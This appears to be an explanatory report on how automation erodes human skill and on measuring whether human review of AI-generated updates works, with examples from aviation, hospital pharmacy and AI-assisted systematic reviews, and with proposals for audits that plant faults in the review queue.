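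Hand-flying skills may be less durable than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

The pilots in *Flying the Needles* had to fly the approach using raw instrument readings, which tests control more finely than staying within 10 knots of a given speed. More recently, an ICAO-sponsored working group found that many pilots relied too much on automation and were weak in basic hand-flying, as Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study*.

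US rules require airline pilots to train in a number of manual manoeuvres, including flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines also encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, when the captain judges that conditions allow it. It warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that passing them may not reveal their real skill, and recommends adding unexpected scenarios.

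Encouraging pilots to practise may not be enough if they expect to get into trouble for it. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the software that monitors flight data. A hospital that counts every departure from the machine's advice as an error would discourage practice in the same way.

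### Forgotten tasks and tasks never learnt

People can forget office work too. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The system used no AI, so the problem does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

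A loss of skill is easy to miss while the software works. The accounts still come out on time, so staff and managers have little reason to ask who could produce them by hand. A manager can easily find out by asking a few people to do the task without the software for a day, before the need arises.

The evidence on newcomers comes from a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, also described in Scientific American. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The quiz measured what people had learnt from one task, so it can't show whether they would have caught up later.

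*The AI Expertise Paradox*, an opinion piece in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the beginners whose output benefits most from AI may be the least prepared to lead their fields later. Careers often reward early output, so a trainee who takes time to learn the material can fall behind one who lets AI do the work. The essay recommends judging trainees on their reasoning, through oral examinations and structured reviews of their decisions. A trainee pharmacist, for instance, could be asked to explain to a senior colleague why a dose limit is right, without looking at the software's summary.

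### How sensible choices can shrink shared knowledge

Each member of a profession can reasonably decide to rely on AI, and the profession as a whole can still end up knowing less. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a mathematical model of this process by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a drug works, and knowledge of the particular case. People who study a case also add to general knowledge, but others get most of that benefit.

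An invented example with much simpler arithmetic shows the mechanism. Suppose investigating an unexpected drug reaction takes a pharmacist 4 units of effort. The answer is worth 6 units to the pharmacist's own hospital and, once published, 10 to other hospitals. The net gain is 2 for the pharmacist's hospital and 12 for all the hospitals together.

Now suppose software gives advice on the case, and following it without investigating is worth 5. Investigating would add only 1 and still cost 4, so the pharmacist sensibly takes the advice. The pharmacist's hospital gets 5 instead of 2, but the other hospitals lose the 10.

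New drugs and diseases keep making old knowledge obsolete, so the shared stock of knowledge shrinks unless people add to it. As it shrinks, studying a particular case becomes less useful, because there is less general knowledge to combine with the findings. If the value of an answer falls in proportion to the stock, the table shows what investigating would add for the pharmacist's own hospital, against a cost of 4.

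| Share of the answer's value that the software supplies | With the full stock of knowledge | With three-quarters of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 |
| One-sixth | 5 | 3.75 |
| Five-sixths | 1 | 0.75 |

With the weaker software, pharmacists keep investigating as long as the stock stays above 80%. If something pushes it down to 75%, they stop, and it keeps falling. This is the model's tipping point. With the better software, they stop investigating no matter how large the stock is, so more accurate advice can leave everyone worse off in the long run. In the end state, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, general knowledge has disappeared and the software's tailored advice is useless without it.

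The proposed policy is a temporary moratorium on such AI, which would let the stock recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy, which would keep people learning. In the example, withdrawing the weaker software when the stock is at three-quarters would make investigating worthwhile again (a benefit of 4.5 against a cost of 4), and the software could return once the stock had passed 80%.

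The result depends on people sharply cutting their own learning when AI improves. According to MIT, AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training, which would include medicine and aviation. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured how much people cut back. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline fits the model, but some of the missing posts may have been routine questions that a chatbot answered just as well.

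The critique also objects to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. The MIT summary partly addresses this objection by stating that if AI does add knowledge, collapse becomes less likely, but erosion continues unless AI adds a very large amount. The assumption is hard to defend in mathematics, where a computer can check a new proof. It is more plausible for a hospital's knowledge, much of which starts with someone noticing a reaction that hasn't been recorded before.

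Capping accuracy would be a poor remedy in a hospital because it would harm today's patients for an uncertain later benefit. The critique calls the cap politically infeasible and recommends better pooling of validated knowledge instead. Pooling also reduces the risk in the model and makes people better off whatever AI does. A hospital can contribute by giving pharmacists paid time to investigate and by publishing what they find, including the reasons for its corrections to the dose table.

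### Four ways to keep skills in use

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Good evidence that seeing the answer first sways people; little on whether the practice preserves skill | Extra time on each case |
| Scheduled unaided work | Recommended by the FAA; mixed results in colonoscopy | Some patients go without useful help |
| Simulator sessions on faulty updates | Practice on familiar failures did not help Casner's pilots; varied practice is more promising | Staff time and the work of inventing faults |
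| A small group of experts | An argument, not a trial | Salaries, and dependence on a few people |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. To avoid this, a pharmacist could write down a dose limit from the trial report before opening the software's draft. Doing this for every entry would cancel much of the time automation saves, but doing it for 10 of the month's 200 changes, chosen at random, would take only a few hours. This is also the easiest of the four measures to start, and it lets pharmacists practice the skill they need for reviewing.

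Scheduled unaided work may not preserve people's skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without the software, and if the fall in detection was real, that practice did not prevent it. The FAA advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless scientific evidence supports the number, and no quota for reviewing updates has such support. Working unaided also reduces detection more among less experienced doctors. In Norway, experienced doctors found polyps about as often without the software as with it. Less experienced doctors found them in about 3 fewer patients per 100 after its removal than while using it, and in about 8 fewer before they had ever used it. Trainees need unaided practice most, so a supervisor could watch the software's markings on a second screen and speak up if the trainee misses a growth.

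Reviewers can practise in simulator sessions without putting patients at risk. A session could give them an update with a hidden fault, such as a limit copied to the wrong illness or a kidney-function field that no longer refreshes, and ask them to find the fault and start a rollback. The faults have to vary. In Casner's study, pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures. Some sessions should contain a sound update, or reviewers will learn to reject everything. Sessions can't entirely replace real work. Most participants in the survey reported by Halldale thought simulator training alone was not enough for manual flying.

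Keeping a small group expert takes fewer resources than keeping everyone expert. Its members would still write some dose limits from the evidence, investigate odd cases and train their successors. They would need to cover the hospital's main specialties, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also reports that experts over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field. Each specialty should have more than one person in the group, and newcomers should spend time in it before the older members retire. The danger of relying on a small group is that everyone else stops paying attention. The group would see the proposed changes, but noticing strange results in patients would fall to ward staff, who still need to know enough to recognize and report them.

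### Which skills are worth keeping

One objection to keeping people skilled is that paying pharmacists to practise setting dose limits is a waste if software sets them better. People have long let machines take over skills, often rightly. Few drivers with satellite navigation need to memorise a city's streets, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points to a long history of similar alarms about new technology.

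This is a good argument against preserving every skill. To decide which ones to keep, a hospital can ask whether a reviewer without the skill would let a bad update through. Pharmacists don't need to convert units quickly, because automated tests reliably catch conversion errors. But they need to be able to notice when reading a trial that it excluded frail patients, because a limit based on that trial could pass every test if nobody thought to write one for those patients. They also need to know what normal results look like on a ward and how to trace a strange result to its source.

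Even within a single job, only some skills are needed to judge an update. A pilot judging a change to a route needs to know where the aircraft should be, but doesn't need to fly smoothly by hand. Captain Collins had plotted his track on a map, and comparing it with the new coordinates would have exposed the change to the waypoint. Keeping track of where the aircraft should be without a computer's help is the kind of task that the pilots in Casner's study found hard.

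Some skills are also worth keeping as a fallback for when the machine fails. Pilots need to be able to fly by hand because an aircraft in flight cannot wait for a repair. A clinic can often postpone a colonoscopy, so it has less need for every doctor to be able to work without the detection software. But somebody still has to judge a new version of that software. A laboratory can confirm whether the growths that doctors removed were adenomas, but it doesn't receive the ones that both the doctor and the software missed. Finding those on a recording of the procedure takes someone who is good at spotting adenomas without help, and a few such people may be enough.

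Fewer skills will be worth keeping as automated tests improve, but an organisation should decide whether to drop each one instead of discovering the loss afterwards, as the accountants did. A wrong decision is slow to reverse, because training a pharmacist who could write a dose table takes years, even though a hospital can restore last month's table in an afternoon.

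## Measuring whether human review works

Even an expert pharmacist can approve a bad update if they have no time to read it. A log entry of a person's approval proves only that someone clicked a button, so an organisation has to measure separately whether its reviewers would stop a faulty update.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose a hospital's software proposes 400 changed recommendations a month, and properly checking each one takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours, but the hospital's one reviewer has only 20, enough for 80 changes, or a fifth of the total. If 8 of the 400 are faulty and the reviewer picks changes at random, they will see 1.6 of the faulty ones on average. A reviewer who catches 70% of the faults they see will stop about 1 of the 8, and about 7 will go into use.

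If the hospital requires a signature for every change, the reviewer has 3 minutes for each. Since 392 of the 400 changes are sound, someone who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time and may go months without hearing of a mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that productivity targets can worsen the problem by rewarding quick acceptance.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer, and told them that university rules required a human overseer. Many experts went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI seemed to mark badly.

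### Sorting changes by risk

A reviewer who can't check every change can start with those most likely to be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) describes software that extracts data from clinical trial reports and sends people the table cells on which its AI agents disagree. Checking 15.6% of the cells raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, and so removed about 42% of the errors. Checking the same number of cells at random would have removed about 16%, even if the reviewer had corrected every error in them.

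If the hospital could sort its changes equally well, the reviewer's 80 would include about 4 of the 8 faults.

| How the hospital checks the 400 changes | Faults seen | Faults stopped | Faults in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at random, 15 minutes each | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| The 80 riskiest, sorted about as well as in *EviSearch* | 4.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The 80 riskiest, sorted perfectly | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
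| All 400, 3 minutes each, if haste cuts the catch rate to 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| All 400, 15 minutes each, with five times the staff | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Perfect sorting would help as much as adding four reviewers, but real sorting ranks some faults too low. This can happen when agents built on similar models agree on the same wrong answer. The reviewer should therefore also check some changes chosen at random. Checking ten a month would find only one or two of the badly sorted faults a year, too few for the hospital to estimate how many it was missing.

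### Automated evidence synthesis

Systematic reviews in medicine are a real case of the same problem. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, screens them against fixed criteria, extracts their data and usually pools the results. Clinical guidelines depend on these reviews. A review can take more than a year, so parts of it may be out of date when it is published (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*).

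Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system called otto-SR that does much of the work of a systematic review. Tested on 32,357 citations, it found 96.7% of the studies that the original reviews had included, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. When extracting data, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers were 79.7% accurate.

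The team then had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international network known for its rigorous methods. It found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. The new data made a result statistically significant in two reviews and made a result lose significance in one. In a conference abstract, Cao (2026) reports that this took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* says the work-years figure assumes one year per review.

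otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the project's web page, says that language models can do this "autonomously". The latest abstract drops that word and explains that two people reviewed every discrepancy. Their work was probably substantial. If otto-SR wrongly accepted 2.1% of citations, as in the first test, it would have let through about 3,000 ineligible ones among the 146,276 it screened. The abstract doesn't give the hours people spent on checking, which a hospital would need to know before relying on the two-day figure. Checking discrepancies also can't reveal an error that the software and the original reviewers both made.

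How people check the software's decisions can matter as much as whether they check them. Suppose a person as sensitive as those graduate researchers could veto any study that otto-SR had accepted, and made errors independently of it. Together they would accept only 79% of eligible studies (0.967 × 0.817), so the human check would eliminate the software's advantage. If the person instead checked the studies that the software had rejected, the two would find 99.4% of eligible studies, but the person would have to read nearly everything.

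### Similar systems in 2026

UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* describes the system as still unreleased in 2026, which makes independent replication difficult. Other teams have tested similar systems, with mixed results:

- *ReviewPilot* (2026) extracted data correctly 70% to 71% of the time, well ahead of two alternatives. In a case study, a researcher had to reinstate three records that it had excluded.
- Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, tested AI systems against 422 published meta-analyses and concluded that they still fall short.
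- *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports 98% to 100% accuracy in extraction. When screening full texts, its software kept at least 99% of the eligible studies but rejected only 6% to 22% of the others. The researchers had tuned it that way, which left people most of the sorting.

These teams used different tasks and definitions, so their figures don't refute otto-SR's, but they suggest that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) found that the best model for screening one topic was not the best for another, so a hospital can't assume that a tool its supplier tested on heart disease will work for psychiatry.

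Requiring human approval also doesn't show that the approval works. *PARIS* (2026) mentions meta-pipe, a system that stops at five points for a mandatory human decision but whose developers have published no validation data. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found the same pattern across published studies, which reported good performance but rarely described safeguards that a reader could verify.

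Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), pairs of people who extracted data from the same papers agreed only 74% of the time on average. Many such differences are harmless. Hamilton and colleagues (2025) repeated the steps of published reviews and found inconsistencies that seldom changed the pooled results meaningfully. A count of disagreements between a reviewer and a machine is therefore of little use until someone establishes which was right and whether the difference mattered.

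### The rules for using these tools

Cochrane and three other organisations allow authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of a review. Their 2025 *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* also requires human oversight and full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains Cochrane's position that authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use a tool. Authors who use a tool built on language models must either verify its output or test its performance within their own review. Flemyng's reasons not to use a tool include having performance claims only from its developer, which for now would count against otto-SR.

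According to March 2026 guidance that Cochrane reproduces, verification usually means that a person reads the whole output. This is safer for a short text, but for thousands of items it recreates the problem of the 400 changes. Testing the tool on a sample takes less time and also produces an error rate.

Guideline bodies take a similar position. NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, said in 2024 that AI used in evidence submitted to it should augment human involvement, not replace it, and that submitters should declare its use. A committee of the US National Academies is updating the Academies' standards for systematic reviews and held a session on AI tools in April 2026.

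These rules don't specify how accurate a tool must be, and Flemyng acknowledges that there is no consensus. Cochrane is therefore running a trial called CESAR, which compares human, partly automated and fully automated work on 10 to 15 review updates. The trial began with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and a tool can be dropped partway through. A tool fails at screening if it finds fewer than 80% of eligible studies, or if the top of the plausible range for its true rate is below 95%. A tool that found 88 of 100 eligible studies would pass the first test but fail the second, because its range ends just under 94%.

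CESAR also has features that a hospital could copy. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the researchers include the time humans spend checking results when they measure how long a task takes. They classify errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion, and run each automated task ten times in a day to see whether the answers change. Gartlehner also discloses that a research institute he works for has invested in Nested Knowledge, and an auditor should declare interests of this kind. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

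### What experiments say about oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias erodes people's ability to control such systems. It examines accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. CSET, the research centre that published the report, concludes in a summary that organisations can reduce the bias but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress.

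Training doesn't remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% and the other scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case.

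The trial was small, and doctors treating real patients can examine them and order tests. But half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, compared with 2% in the example of the 400 changes. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a hospital reviewer might do worse than the doctors in the trial.

People can also replace a machine's correct answers with wrong ones. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, it still beat people working without AI, so these findings are a reason to choose carefully what a person may overrule, not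 to remove the AI. Most of the experiments tested single decisions, while a reviewer of updates can take longer and compare versions.

Pairing a human with a machine may combine their weaknesses, but regulators often see that each has different strengths and expect the pair to combine those. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

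*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. It argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security and making it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before the public can review and approve the plan.

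This criticism fits a rule that requires only a signature. It is weaker against review in which people have enough time, a sorted queue and the authority to refuse, but few of the experiments have tested that kind of review. In either case, Green is right to demand evidence in advance, and a hospital can provide it by measuring its own reviewers.

### Why override rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. A low rate doesn't prove that the machine is good, nor does a moderate rate prove that people are paying attention, though managers may read the rates that way. In an invented example, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50.

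| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 40 | 20 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 10 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Right before review | 95% | 80% |
| Right after review | 98% | 79% |

The table is based on the assumption that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. Review helps patients on ward A. On ward B it does slightly more harm than good, and staff miss nine-tenths of the wrong recommendations.

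A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 5% to 2% after an update, the machine may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real problems from noise. Judging how well someone does this requires both the share of faults they catch and the share of sound changes they wrongly reject, which an override rate combines into one number.

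The second figure matters more than it may seem. If the reviewer of the 400 changes rejects 5% of the good ones they see, they reject about 4 good changes a month while stopping 1 bad one. That can still be worthwhile if the bad change would have injured someone and the good ones can wait, but the hospital should know it is making that trade.

### What an auditor should measure

The best way to test human review is to plant faults. Each month, an auditor adds a few faulty changes to the review queue without telling the reviewer which they are, and blocks them all from reaching patients. The auditor should base them on real faults, such as a limit copied to the wrong illness. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 in a year, the catch rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Planting many more would narrow that range but also make faults common enough to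 keep reviewers unusually alert.

Some planted faults should enter the queue before the software sorts it, because the sorting may send them to the bottom. In the example with random selection, the reviewer catches 70% of the faults they see, but the hospital catches 14% of all faults. A report to the hospital's board should give both figures, since more training would improve the first and more hours or better sorting would improve the second.

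Two further measures are the time from the start of a fault to its detection and the time from detection to repair. Combining them would hide where the delay lies. Brigham and Women's Hospital was slow to notice that its amiodarone alert was broken but fixed it in a day. When the hospital's system made unneeded drug suggestions, users reported them almost at once but waited 19 days for the repair. The first case called for better monitoring charts and the second for a faster repair team. Average detection times are always underestimates because they exclude the faults nobody has found yet, which last the longest.

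The share of operators' corrections that the hospital adopts indicates whether their knowledge reaches the system, but no single percentage is right. If the share is near zero, nobody may be reading the reports, and if it is near 100%, they may be adopted without testing. The auditor should therefore also check that each rejected correction has a recorded reason.

Finally, the auditor should ask whether a reviewer has ever stopped a release. A record with no refusals is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that review is a formality. Suppose a hospital has had 24 releases, each with a 1 in 12 chance of a serious fault, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones. There is still about a one in four chance that they would have stopped none. The auditor could find out sooner by planting a faulty release. If someone did stop a release, the auditor should find out what happened next, including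 whether a manager overruled them and whether they would do it again.

### Blame without power

A reviewer's signature can also settle who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the company behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes such people as scapegoats and warns against giving people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Similarly, the chief inspector attributed the Erebus crash to Captain Collins's decision to continue at low level, although nobody had told Collins that his route had moved.

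Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas and colleagues adopt, list four requirements for effective oversight. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Even a conscientious doctor may lack the first two if a neural network they use is updated without notice.

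The example of the 400 changes shows that a reviewer may be responsible for few of the faults that go into use. Of the roughly 7 such faults each month, the reviewer never saw 6.4 and overlooked about 0.5. The maker created all of them, and the employer chose to allow 20 hours for 100 hours of work.

| Who answers for a faulty update | What they can change | The case for it | The case against it |
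|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Design, testing, notices, speed of repair | It knows what changed and can fix every copy at once | It may not know the hospital's patients or staffing, and may release fewer useful updates |
| The employer | Choice of system, contracts, reviewers' hours, who may stop a release | It decides whether review is possible | It may be unable to inspect the model, and can pass the blame down to staff |
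| The reviewer | Their own checks and reports | They know the patients and may be the last to see the fault | They see a fraction of the changes and may have no power to refuse |

Holding the reviewer mainly responsible is the worst of these options. It encourages care, but it doesn't supply the missing 80 hours of review time, and a frightened reviewer may reject useful changes or stop admitting mistakes. The maker should answer for faults that reasonable testing would have found and for failing to announce a change. The employer should answer for installing a system it couldn't check and for any shortage of review time. Before signing a contract, a hospital that can't inspect a model can still demand test results and the right to refuse updates.

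This leaves the reviewer responsible for what they could do, such as reading the changes they say they have read and reporting any doubts. Cochrane's rule that authors answer for their use of AI is fairer than a similar rule would be for most hospital staff, because authors can choose the tool, test it and decide not to use it, which a ward doctor usually can't do.

The approval screen should offer a "not checked" button alongside "approve" and "reject". With only those two options, a reviewer who runs out of time has to sign for changes they haven't seen. The third button would keep the record accurate and give the hospital a monthly count of the changes that nobody reviewed. The hospital would then have to decide whether to hold those changes back, pay for more review hours, or release them in its own name.
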